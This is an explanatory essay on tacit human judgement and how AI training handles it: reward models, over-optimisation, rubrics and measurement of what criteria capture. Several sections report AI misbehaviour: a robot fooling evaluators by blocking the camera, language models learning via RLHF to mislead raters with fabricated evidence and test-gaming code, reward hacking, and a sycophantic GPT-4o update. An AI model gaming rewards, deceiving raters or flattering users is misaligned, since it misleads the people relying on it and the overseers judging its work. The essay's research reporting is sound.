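# Knowledge that cannot be put into words: training AI systems on tacit human judgement and finding out what they know

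## What does it mean to know something one cannot put into words?

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that shows in what someone does or judges but that they cannot fully state. People use it when they ride a bicycle or pick a friend's face out of a crowd. The term comes from Michael Polanyi (1891–1976), a Budapest-born chemist who gave up a chair in physical chemistry at Manchester for one in social sciences (Smith, 2003, *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge*). Philosophers and psychologists have argued over the idea ever since. It now also matters in practice for artificial intelligence (AI), because developers train systems on human judgements that the judges cannot explain, and the systems store what they learn in a form that nobody can read directly.

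### Knowing how, and failing to tell

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle first drew the distinction between knowing that something is the case and knowing how to do something, in *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945). He was attacking the view that acting intelligently means consulting a truth or a rule and then carrying it out. In his example, a good chess player teaches a poor one every rule and tactical tip he can think of. The poor player memorises them and can recite them all, but he may still play badly because he does not see which tip fits the position, or sees it and cannot apply it. His teacher could add a rule about when to use the other rules, but the pupil would have to apply that one well too. Adding more rules would only repeat the problem, so at some point a person must be able to apply a rule without consulting another.

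ACM Ubiquity's *Why We Don't Know Know-How* describes an expert cyclist, Destin Sandlin, whose friends built him a bicycle on which the front wheel turns the opposite way from the handlebar. He could not ride it, even though he knew exactly what was different about it.

Ryle thought one could always, in principle, explain why a skilled person succeeds, and he cited cookery books and Aristotle's logic as principles that somebody had extracted from good practice. Such rules help learners: "They belong to manuals for novices." But he denied that having the description amounts to having the skill. Kremer (2017), in *Ryle's "Intellectualist Legend" in Historical Context*, relates that Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson later attacked even that, arguing that knowing how is itself a species of knowing that. Their dispute with Ryle is about what sort of thing a skill is, while Polanyi was concerned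 with whether the skilled person can describe it.

Polanyi's slogan was that "we can know more than we can tell", and his *Tacit Knowing* (1962) offered a reason. In any skilled act a person relies on many particulars while attending to something else, for example on small muscular movements while attending to the road, or on the set of the eyes and mouth while attending to whose face it is. Turning attention to the particulars disrupts the skill, as a batsman finds if he looks at his bat instead of the ball. Polanyi drew some of his best evidence from face recognition. The British police of his day assembled likenesses from a slide file of 550 facial characteristics, and even then the composite picture served only as one clue among others. The atomic spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over photographs of Gold, his suspected accomplice, and recognised him only from a film of him walking.

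Polanyi anticipated the objection that scientists can film a cyclist and work out the movements. He agreed that they can, but the cyclist could already ride before they did so and could not have told them how.

That reply leaves it open how strong the "cannot" is. Harry Collins, a sociologist who studied how scientists pass on their skills, sorted tacit knowledge by the reason it goes unsaid. Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, distinguishes three kinds:

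- **Relational** tacit knowledge goes unsaid for no deep reason. Somebody is keeping a secret, or does not realise what the other person needs to hear, like a host who forgets to warn a guest that the front door sticks.
- **Somatic** tacit knowledge lies in the workings of the body. Balancing on a bicycle is the usual example.
- **Collective** tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people pick it up by living in it. Chicago Reference, summarising Collins's 2010 book on the subject, gives the example of riding that same bicycle through traffic.

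Relational knowledge can matter a lot in practice. In the 1970s Collins visited British laboratories that were trying to copy a new design of laser, and found that no scientist succeeded using written sources alone. Success depended partly on an electrical property of a particular lead. People who copied a working laser got this property right by making the lead short, without knowing why it mattered.

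Collins ranks his kinds by how strongly they resist being made explicit. People can spell out relational knowledge, at least a piece at a time. Science can in principle spell out somatic knowledge, and for cycling Polanyi himself supplied a formula. A rider who tips by an angle α must steer into a curve on that side whose radius r obeys

r ∝ v² / α

where v is the speed. Double the speed and the curve must be four times as wide; double the tilt and it must be half as wide. No human rides by working this out, though a fast enough robot might. For collective knowledge Collins sees no route from present science to a full statement, while allowing that some genius may find one tomorrow.

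In *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, the philosopher Tim Thornton objects that the robot's success changes nothing about what the human cyclist knows or how she knows it, so Collins has described the task and overlooked the knower. The objection seems right. Whether a particular person can put what she knows into words is a separate question from whether anyone can, and the two questions had different answers for at least one well-studied skill.

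### Chick sexers and shoppers

Egg producers want to remove male chicks before paying to feed them, but day-old males and females look almost alike. Professional sexers turn the chick's vent outward, glance at a bump the size of a pinhead and sort about 1,000 birds an hour with over 98% accuracy. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports the sexers' claim that in many cases they have no idea how they decide.

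Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, tried to find out what chick sexers see. Biederman had puzzled on and off for almost two decades over 18 published pictures of chick genitals, unable to tell which feature separated the sexes. Nearly every psychologist he asked had failed too. The two researchers then watched and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed some 55 million chicks in 50 years, and had him circle the part that mattered in each picture. Once they knew where to look, they saw the difference themselves. That part bulges outward in males and is flat or hollow in females. They sketched the two shapes, and Carlson agreed that this was the difference between the sexes.

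Thirty-six students and faculty members with no experience sorted the 18 pictures, half of which showed males, without learning how well they had done. The participants at Santa Cruz then spent about a minute reading an instruction sheet. It showed where to find the bump, and compared the male shape to a ball or a watermelon and the female shape to an upside-down pine tree or something flattish. They then sorted the pictures again in a new order.

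| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Novices who read the sheet | 60.5% | 84% |
| 16 novices who did not | 59.0% | 54.1% |
| Five professional sexers | 72% (one test) | – |

Guessing would give 50%. Before the instruction, the novices' accuracy on each picture correlated only weakly with the professionals' (0.21). Afterwards the correlation was 0.82, so the novices now tended to get the same pictures wrong as the professionals, who had an average of 24 years in the job.

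A minute's reading did not turn the novices into chick sexers. The professionals did much worse on the pictures than they do at work, partly because the pictures came from an article on rare and difficult types. A sexer with a live bird can also press the bump and watch it change shape, and the novices had none of the hand skill. The simple contrast does not show on some unusual birds, which sexers spend years learning one type at a time. The comparison also has a small weakness, because the untaught group were all at another university, in Buffalo, rather than randomly assigned, although the two groups performed similarly at the start.

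Still, much of the visual judgement could be put into words, though nobody had yet done so in a usable way. The sexers already described males as "round" and females as "pointy". None of those interviewed recalled seeing a simple diagram in training; they had learned by sorting live birds and having experts check the results. In Collins's terms, much of this tacit knowledge was relational. Outsiders with a theory of how people see shapes were needed to notice what was worth saying.

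People explain their ordinary choices far more fluently than chick sexers explain their judgements, but *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) presents evidence that this fluency is misleading. In one study, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They favoured the rightmost pair over the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position when interviewers asked for their reasons. When asked directly whether position could have influenced them, virtually everyone denied it.

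In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name a detergent, among other things. Across eight such questions, memorising the pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, such as "Tide" for the detergent, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying that Tide is the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

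Nisbett and Wilson's explanation is that people asked for their reasons judge what would plausibly cause such a choice and report that, rather than finding the reasons by introspection. One result fits this especially well. Students read a harrowing passage from a novel, some with a descriptive paragraph included and others without it, and the paragraph made no measurable difference to the emotional impact. Those who had read it believed it had added to the impact. Those who had not read it predicted almost exactly the same effect, though they had no experience of it to draw on.

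The two psychologists acknowledged that they had picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, that some participants may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish, and that the studies do not show that people can never report their reasons accurately. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) called the article's legacy mixed because it was perhaps the most cited article in recent consciousness studies, but no experimental programme was continuing it.

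For anyone trying to train a machine on human judgement, the shoppers' false explanations are a worse problem than the chick sexers' lack of one, because a false rule is harder to notice than a missing one. Biederman and Shiffrar avoided this problem by asking their expert to point to the relevant area before anyone proposed a rule, and then testing the rule on people who had nothing else to go on.

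### From written rules to trained models

AI researchers ran into the problem when they built expert systems, programs that give advice by working through if-then rules, most of which came from specialists. An expert system for soybean diseases, for instance, needs rules that lead from a plant's symptoms to a diagnosis. Getting the rules from specialists was the bottleneck. Michalski and Chilausky (1980), in *Knowledge acquisition by encoding expert rules versus computer induction from examples*, wrote that this usually took a great deal of time and effort, and compared it with having a program work out rules from examples. Experts proved better at supplying good examples than at formulating rules, and in early experiments the programs' rules sometimes performed better than the experts' own.

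Learning from examples avoids the bottleneck because the expert only has to judge. Subbarao Kambhampati, writing in Communications of the ACM, credits it with the progress in recognising faces, objects and speech, where people have no conscious theory to pass on and labelled examples had become plentiful. He also complains that researchers now use it for tasks where people do have good rules. Researchers have trained a system on billions of examples to solve Rubik's Cube, whose rules are simple and known.

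The early learning programs often produced rules that a person could read. Most of today's systems do not. A *model*, in the sense used here, is a system whose behaviour was learned from data and which consists of stored numbers instead of written rules. The usual kind is a neural network, made of many simple units in layers. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds up the results and passes the total through a fixed function to the next layer:

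output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Here the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights and b is another stored number that shifts the total. *Activations* are the numbers the units compute while the network processes an input. They change with every input, while the weights change only with further training.

*Training* sets the weights, which start out more or less random. The network processes an example, a program measures how far the output is from the desired one, and a procedure called backpropagation works out which way to adjust each weight to reduce the error slightly. This process repeats with one example after another, often many millions of times. A *language model* is a network trained this way to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. Developers then usually train it further, partly on people's comparisons between its answers, to make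 it useful as an assistant.

Suppose someone trained a network on thousands of labelled photographs of chicks. It might sort new photographs very well although nobody had told it about the bulge. If it did use the bulge, no line in the program would record that. The information would be spread over many weights and would appear as an unlabelled pattern of activations when the network ran. Lowney (2026) sees a close parallel between such networks and Polanyi's tacit knowing, and notes in *The Rise of the Machine* that programmers have no direct access to what the units in the middle layers are doing.

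### Two gaps

People cannot fully state their judgement, so they have to convey it to a machine through examples and choices, or through written criteria that may leave some of it out. Learning from examples removes the need to state the judgement in full, but the trained machine's knowledge then does not come in a form that the people who depend on it can read.

Collins's scheme does not fit trained models well. He counts building a machine that performs a task as one way of making the knowledge explicit, because nobody would build a machine unless they could use and interpret it. But people can use a trained model without being able to interpret it. Lowney points out that cars now drive themselves through traffic to a destination, which Collins once argued computers would never do. Training a network to drive, however, does not give the engineer the unwritten rules of the road in words.

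What a model learns can also differ from what its makers intended. Kambhampati cites a commercially approved system for detecting melanoma, a skin cancer, that was easily misled by surgical ink on the skin beside harmless moles. Researchers could catch the mistake because they knew which moles were harmless. Chick sexers could also check their judgements, because when two of them disagreed about a bird, they cut it open and looked. Trainees learned from answers of that kind, and Biederman and Shiffrar could use them to score a rule. Someone judging whether an essay is good or a plan is safe seldom has such a definite answer to check against.

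## How can a judgement nobody can state become a training objective?

A person who cannot say what makes an essay good can usually still say which of two essays is better. Developers collect many such choices, train one model to predict them, and use its predictions to train another model. This technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

### Turning choices into a score

Training starts with pairs of outputs for the same task, say two answers to one question, and someone picks the better of each pair. From many such picks developers fit a *reward model*, which takes in an output and returns a single number, its score. They then train the *task model*, the one that will do the actual work. It produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes the high-scoring ones more likely in future. (Reinforcement learning is the general term for learning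 from rewards in this way.)

The link between scores and choices is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two outputs, then

P(a person prefers A to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

The chance that A wins depends only on the gap between the scores. A gap of 0 means an even chance, a gap of 1 means A wins 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Chess ratings work in much the same way.

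Suppose readers prefer essay A to essay B three times out of four, and B to essay C three times out of four. Odds of three to one correspond to a score gap of ln 3, or about 1.1, so the scores could be 0 for C, 1.1 for B and 2.2 for A. Nobody has compared A with C, but the gap of 2.2 implies that readers would prefer A nine times out of ten. If the task model then writes a new essay, D, and the reward model scores it 3.0, the formula predicts that readers would prefer D to A 69% of the time, even though no reader has seen D.

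With thousands of outputs, a computer finds the scores by adjusting the reward model's weights to make this quantity as small as possible:

loss = − Σ ln P(the choice the person actually made)

If the reward model scores A one point above B and the person picks A, that comparison adds 0.31 to the loss. If the person picks B, it adds 1.31 and leads to a bigger correction. All the scores come from the same weights, so each correction also shifts the scores of similar outputs. This lets a few hundred choices guide the scoring of outputs that nobody has judged, but it also introduces mistakes in those scores.

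Researchers had already tried learning from comparisons on simpler problems. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled the method up to modern neural networks, and later work on language models follows their approach. They used comparisons because people were more consistent when comparing clips than when giving absolute scores. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and typically took three to five seconds to choose between them. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 choices were enough to nearly match training on the true reward, which the system never saw. Atari games were harder, and 5,500 choices gave mixed results.

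Those tasks already had a known reward. The team also wanted to train behaviour for which no reward existed, and picked a backflip. They taught a simulated robot to flip, land upright and do it again by judging about 900 pairs of clips, which took less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post by one of the two laboratories involved, reports that the researchers also spent two hours writing a formula that rewarded backward rotation, height and a few other quantities. The formula produced a less elegant backflip.

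The same post describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera. The evaluators approved because it appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

### Why the score is a proxy

A reward model's score is a *proxy objective*, a measurable quantity that training optimises in place of what people want. The score may not match what raters would choose, and the raters may choose something other than what they want, as they did with the robot hand.

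Goodhart's law, the general warning about proxies, is named after Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. It is usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes several ways this can happen to a reward model.

The mildest is plain noise. Suppose the score equals true quality plus an independent random error, with both following a bell curve around zero. Then the average true quality of outputs with score x is

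x · Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

Selecting for high scores partly selects for errors that raise the score. If quality and error vary equally, an output that scores 4 has an average quality of 2. This is disappointing but not dangerous, because average quality still rises with the score.

For quality to fall, something else has to go wrong. Longer answers may have been better among the outputs that people compared, and the reward model may have learned to score length highly. The task model then learns to write answers far longer than any the raters saw, at lengths where more words no longer help. Gao and colleagues had seen such overlong answers in other experiments. The longer answers may also have been better only because they were more informative, in which case padding would not improve an answer. A sufficiently capable model might actively manipulate the score, though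 Gao and colleagues thought the models they tested were too weak to do so.

How bad can it get? Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, answer this for an objective that leaves out something people value. In their mathematical model, the state of the world consists of several attributes that a person cares about, and a machine's objective mentions only some of them. They assume that:

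- more of any attribute is better for the person, and more of any mentioned attribute raises the proxy;
- the attributes compete for limited resources;
- each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall;
- the machine keeps going until the proxy is as high as it can get.

Their first theorem is that if the process settles, every attribute the proxy leaves out ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above that value, the machine could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise the proxy, so the process would not yet have settled.

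The second theorem says that full optimisation can leave the person at or below any level of well-being, however low, if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. This holds exactly when, for every level of well-being, the set of achievable states at least that good is compact (closed and bounded). Roughly, this means the person cannot stay at or above a given level while some attribute rises or falls without limit, so gains in one attribute cannot make up for unlimited losses in another.

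Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a website that recommends content. Its designer values advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being equally, so the total value is their sum. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100, so the best possible state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. Suppose, for example, that the site starts with 3 each of revenue and engagement and 6.4 each of diversity and well-being, a total of 18.8, and that no amount can go below zero. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement, and takes evenly from the other two, first raises the total to 20, so anyone who checked early would conclude that it was working. It then continues until revenue and engagement reach 7.1 each and the other two fall to zero, which reduces the total to 14.1.

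Real training differs from this in two helpful ways, because developers stop it at some point and a reward model evaluates the whole output instead of a short list of attributes. But a reward model can only learn to reward what affected the raters' choices, and people whose judgement is tacit can't list what they value to check whether anything is missing.

### Where the turning point lies

*Over-optimisation* means pushing a proxy so far that its score keeps rising while the real goal gets worse. Measuring it with human raters would take a very large number of ratings, so Gao and colleagues replaced the raters with a reward model of 6 billion weights and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on those labels. They optimised against the smaller models and measured how the large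 model's score changed.

They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n sampling, leaves the task model unchanged: it writes n answers and the reward model picks its favourite. To measure how far either method had moved from the starting model, they used the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. This is the average, over the answers given after optimisation, of

ln(probability of the answer after optimisation / probability before)

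It is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-n it comes to ln n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the true score R followed these curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α reflects how fast quality improves at first, and β reflects how strongly the improvement fades and then reverses. Quality peaks where the slope is zero, which is at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning.

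With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, the turning point is at d = 2.5, which means choosing from about 1,400 answers.

| Answers to choose from | d | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 147 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 1,400 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 1.2 |

For reinforcement learning with α = 1 and β = 0.4, the true score would peak at 1.8 when d = 4.5 and lose all its gains by d = 12.2. The reward model's own score keeps rising after the peak, so a developer who watched only that score would not see the decline.

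Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, which is better evidence than a good fit to data they had already seen. Larger reward models and more comparisons led to higher peaks, while reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned very little. A larger task model did not over-optimise more than a smaller one, though they tried only two sizes.

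Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train the task model directly on people's choices, but they have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts used as a proxy for true quality.

More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit for a simplified setting in which the quality of possible answers follows a bell curve with spread σ:

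gain ≤ σ √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once K exceeds roughly the logarithm of M, the limit stops rising and further divergence only adds risk.

They then tested how quality depended on the amount of data, using a model of 70 billion weights as the source of truth and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable quality grew in line with √ln M, where M is the number of comparisons. √ln M rises by only 40% over this 500-fold range. The exact form of the growth is less certain than its slowness. For the smallest reward model, ln M fitted almost as well as its square root (R² of 0.990 against 0.992), while a straight line fitted badly (0.571). The pattern also held when noise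 changed about a third of the labels.

All these experiments use a model as the rater. They measure how a reward model departs from that rater, whose judgements count as correct by definition.

### When people are the target

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had human raters judge a language model's work on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Both tasks had known correct answers, so the researchers could tell when raters were wrong. Raters had three minutes for each story question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct verdicts.

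The team trained two versions of the story model, one with a reward model built for the task and one with a general reward model based on chatbot users' preferences. For programming, the team rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because the raters tended to rely on a couple of simple tests.

| | Stories, task-specific reward | Stories, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval by raters | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
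| Raters' error rate, before and after training | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The trained models made up more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test that a rater thought of. In one example, such a program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the program written before training passed 58.3%.

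In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and found that it had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of them no longer held enough information to settle the question. The reward model had not seen the story at all. Training could therefore reward arguments for sounding right, but hardly for reaching the correct answer.

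Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model, using full stories instead of cut ones, a newer language model and a prompt to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% along with the reward model's score. When they put the cuts back but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to guessing but no longer fell as the score rose, so the cuts were not the whole explanation. They did not repeat the study with human raters. They also found cuts in roughly a third of the programming problems, but said they would be somewhat surprised if these explained most of the effect in that task.

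*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They argue that such cuts are common in widely used training software, and that withholding the story imitates people who have no time to check a long source.

The critics are right that the story results are weak evidence about ordinary, well-run training. A system that can earn reward by being correct may well do so. But the reply is also right that if neither the raters nor the reward model can check an answer, persuasiveness is most of what they can reward. For some tasks, debugging cannot give the raters the information they lack.

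A clearer case is the update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

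The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. This explanation is OpenAI's own, and the company published no experiment that separates the effects of the changes.

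OpenAI had tested the model before release. The automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off". Their tacit judgement had picked up a fault that the measurements did not show, but OpenAI overrode it because they could not quantify it. OpenAI later called releasing the update the wrong decision, and has since committed to blocking releases on such grounds even when the measurements look good.

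### Training on one researcher's taste

Taste in research ideas is about as hard to state as any judgement. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to train a small language model on it. Two PhD students and three language models each rated the same 2,000 proposals, and the team fitted a separate reward model to each rater. On pairs of ideas from requests outside the training set, the two students' reward models predicted their own student's preferences 77% and 80% of the time, and the other student's about 75% of the time. Reward models fitted to the language models' ratings predicted the students' preferences only 46–67% of the time, though they also worked from different inputs.

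The team expected trouble at the next step. A model that learned to please such a reward model might produce polished descriptions, repackage existing literature or claim to have run experiments that never took place. So they had another model rewrite each idea in neutral language before the reward model scored it, and they subtracted penalties:

reward = taste score − penalties for weak faithfulness, novelty, feasibility, significance and coherence − penalties for bad format and excess length

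A language model acting as quality judge set the first five penalties by written criteria.

To see which safeguards mattered, Gu and colleagues removed them one at a time and had GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the three language-model raters, compare the results with those of the full system. Terra preferred the full system to the version without the quality judge in 69 of 76 comparisons. The taste score in both versions came from a reward model fitted to Terra's own ratings, yet optimising it with only length and format checks produced ideas that Terra liked much less. Terra preferred the full system to the version without the neutral rewriting in only 45 of 76 comparisons. If Terra had no preference, a margin at least that large would occur about one time in seven.

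The evidence from people is weaker. The students preferred their own tailored model to GPT-4.1, an older general model, in 19 and 17 out of 30 comparisons, which is too close to an even split to show much. The quality judge is also a proxy, and it doesn't measure whatever its written criteria leave out. Gu and colleagues say its reliability still needs to be examined, and they did not test whether the idea-writing model had learned to exploit the judge.

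### How well the remedies work

Developers most often respond to over-optimisation by penalising drift from the starting model. Instead of the score alone, they maximise

average score − λ · KL divergence

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The best solution multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(score/λ) and rescales the results to add up to one. Say the starting model gives a plain answer 90% of the time and an elaborate one 10% of the time, and the reward model scores them 0 and 2. With λ = 1 the elaborate answer's share rises to 45%. With λ = 0.5 it rises to 86%. A weak penalty amounts to trusting the reward model more.

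In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked like stopping training early. It kept the task model from drifting as far, but at any given distance the true quality was no better than without it. They warned that this result might depend on their settings. If it holds generally, the penalty helps only developers who know roughly how far the model can drift before true quality starts to fall. Aouad and colleagues propose letting the allowed divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. They have tested this rule only with a model as the rater, and they simulated optimisation by selecting and reweighting ready-made answers instead of training a task model.

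Correcting for one known flaw is not enough either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tests a penalty on response length, the best-known shortcut. The penalty did not stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

Another remedy is to fit several reward models and combine their scores, so that an output has to score well on more than one. Christiano and colleagues averaged several in 2017. According to the title of a later paper by Eisenstein and others, which Aouad and colleagues cite, ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Combining reward models helps where they disagree, but models trained on the same comparisons can share the same mistake.

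There is stronger evidence for collecting fresh feedback during training. As the task model changes, it produces outputs unlike those that people first compared, and new comparisons can correct the reward model's judgements of these outputs. When Christiano and colleagues instead collected all the comparisons at the start, training went badly. In the game Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless volleys.

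Gao and colleagues worked out what repeated rounds should be worth. If developers cover the same distance d in k equal rounds, and fit a new reward model for each, the true score should rise by

β d ln k

With β = 0.4 and d = 4.5, as in the earlier example, four rounds would add 2.5 to a score of 1.8. This calculated figure assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up, and the calculation must break down when the rounds become very short. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell reach a similar conclusion with a mathematical model in which a person who keeps changing which attributes the objective includes can end up better off, even under pessimistic assumptions about the machine.

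All of these remedies keep the reward model closer to the raters or limit the harm when it strays from them, but none of them corrects the raters' own mistakes. OpenAI had plenty of fresh user feedback when it trained the sycophantic GPT-4o. Training a system to answer questions in this way could likewise teach it to report what observers would believe. More comparisons from people who could not judge depth would only have reinforced the robot hand's trick, and a better view of the object solved that problem.

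## How much of human judgement is lost when it is written down as criteria?

Developers can also write down what makes a piece of work good and have a machine check for it. A program can run fixed checks, such as counting the tests that failed before a code change and pass after it. A *rubric* is a written list of criteria that a person or model uses to grade an output. It can cover more than a program can, because a language model can judge whether a code change is easy to review without anyone defining that in code. A reward model learns directly from people's choices, so training it requires no stated criteria.

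A program gives the same work the same verdict every time, but it can check only what someone can define exactly. Anyone can read a rubric and dispute it, but it leaves out whatever its writers did not think of or could not express. A model trained directly on human comparisons can learn standards that nobody stated, including some that nobody wanted, and nobody can identify those standards by reading its weights. Much of the recent progress in training has come from programs and rubrics, while comparisons have become expensive to collect as tasks grow longer and more complicated.

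### Measuring what the criteria capture

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares the three methods on the same judgements. Its 2.8 million texts come from software, mathematics, law, academic research, journalism, fiction and humour. The judgements are verdicts that people had already given in ordinary life, rather than ratings collected for the study. The 42 tasks include predicting whether a project accepted a change to its code, whether a paper won a prize, and how many readers voted for a story on the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts.

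For each task the team built one predictor from programs alone, one from programs and rubrics together, and a full model trained on the texts and verdicts themselves. They scored each predictor by its AUC, which is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen successful text above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect predictor 1. The share of people's preference that the criteria capture is then

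articulated share = (AUC of the criteria − 0.5) / (AUC of the full model − 0.5)

For votes on stories, the criteria scored 0.665 and the full model 0.792. Chance is 0.5, so the criteria captured 0.165 / 0.292, or about 57%, of the full model's improvement over chance. Spangher and colleagues call the difference between the two scores the *articulability gap*. Its size means little unless the list of criteria is about as good as it can be and the full model does not rely on shortcuts. Most of their work went into meeting those two conditions.

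The researchers used four existing search methods to find criteria. In one of these, a language model is given some texts with their verdicts and proposes criteria, then is given the texts that those criteria got wrong and proposes more. The researchers also drew on a collection of 53,413 criteria from professional guidance, published rubrics and community rules. They turned each criterion into both a program and an instruction for a language model, refined the wording automatically, and kept those that helped predict the verdicts. On the stories, the AUC rose from 0.607 with 8 criteria to 0.665 with 144, and was levelling off at about 0.668.

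They estimated the value of criteria not yet found with a method that ecologists use for species not yet seen. If a new catch still contains many unfamiliar species, many more probably remain. The formula is

value still to be found ≤ G · μ / (1 − μ)

where G is the gain from the latest round of searching and μ is the share of that round's proposals that were new. This is what all later rounds would add up to if each gained μ times as much as the one before. Say the last round raised the AUC by 0.004 and 40% of its proposals were new. Further searching would then add less than 0.003. The estimate assumes that the most valuable criteria tend to turn up early. When the team cut seven of its own searches short at 30 points in all, the estimate held every time.

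However, the formula only estimates what more of the same kind of search would find. A different approach may find more, as Biederman and Shiffrar's did with chick sexing. Spangher and colleagues had no rubric written by a specialist, and they acknowledge that one might capture what theirs missed.

The full model could also do well for the wrong reasons. For instance, horror prompts might attract both more first-person stories and more votes, and the model would then learn to favour the first person. To find such spurious cues, the team scrambled the texts to see whether the model could still predict the verdicts, checked whether a suspect feature still mattered among otherwise similar texts, and asked a language model whether the feature reflected a text's circumstances instead of its quality. They tried out their tests by adding a footnote mark to 55% of the successful jokes and 15% of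 the others, and the tests detected it. When they found a cue, they deleted it from the texts, compared only texts that shared it, or subtracted its estimated effect from the predictors' scores.

In the worked example, allowing for 70 spurious cues lowered the full model's AUC on the stories by about 0.05, and the curve was heading towards 0.73. Spangher and colleagues estimate that the criteria miss 34–43% of the preference for this task. If the full model fell to 0.73 and the criteria stayed at 0.665, the criteria would still miss 28%, so 43% looks like the upper end.

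Other explanations do not account for the gap. Better wording of the criteria would have added at most 0.05 to the AUC on any task, and a better grading model at most 0.031. Changing how the criteria's scores were combined made no difference.

### Where the gap is large

Grouped by field, the criteria captured at least 85% of the preference in software, mathematics, law and journalism, and 61–85% in humour, fiction and academic peer review. Individual tasks varied more:

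| What the predictor had to predict | Share captured by the criteria |
|---|---|
| Readers' votes on stories | 57% |
| How often others cite a paper | 58% |
| Whether a conference accepts a paper | 61% |
| Whether a paper wins a prize | 64% |
| Software tasks | 72–92% |
| Mathematics tasks | 74–92% |
| Readers' votes on jokes | about 85% |
| Whether a story makes a best-of list | all of it |

Programs alone captured between 13% and 80%. They did badly even where one would expect them to do well. On a question-and-answer site for mathematics, programs that checked correctness barely predicted which answer the asker accepted (an AUC of 0.55 at most), while rubric criteria such as "brief, inevitable, clear argument" reached about 0.65.

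Rubrics captured most of human judgement of humour, though programs captured little. This surprised the researchers, who had expected jokes to be among the hardest things to capture in words. The two strongest criteria were whether people would share the joke and whether it misdirects the listener before a reveal.

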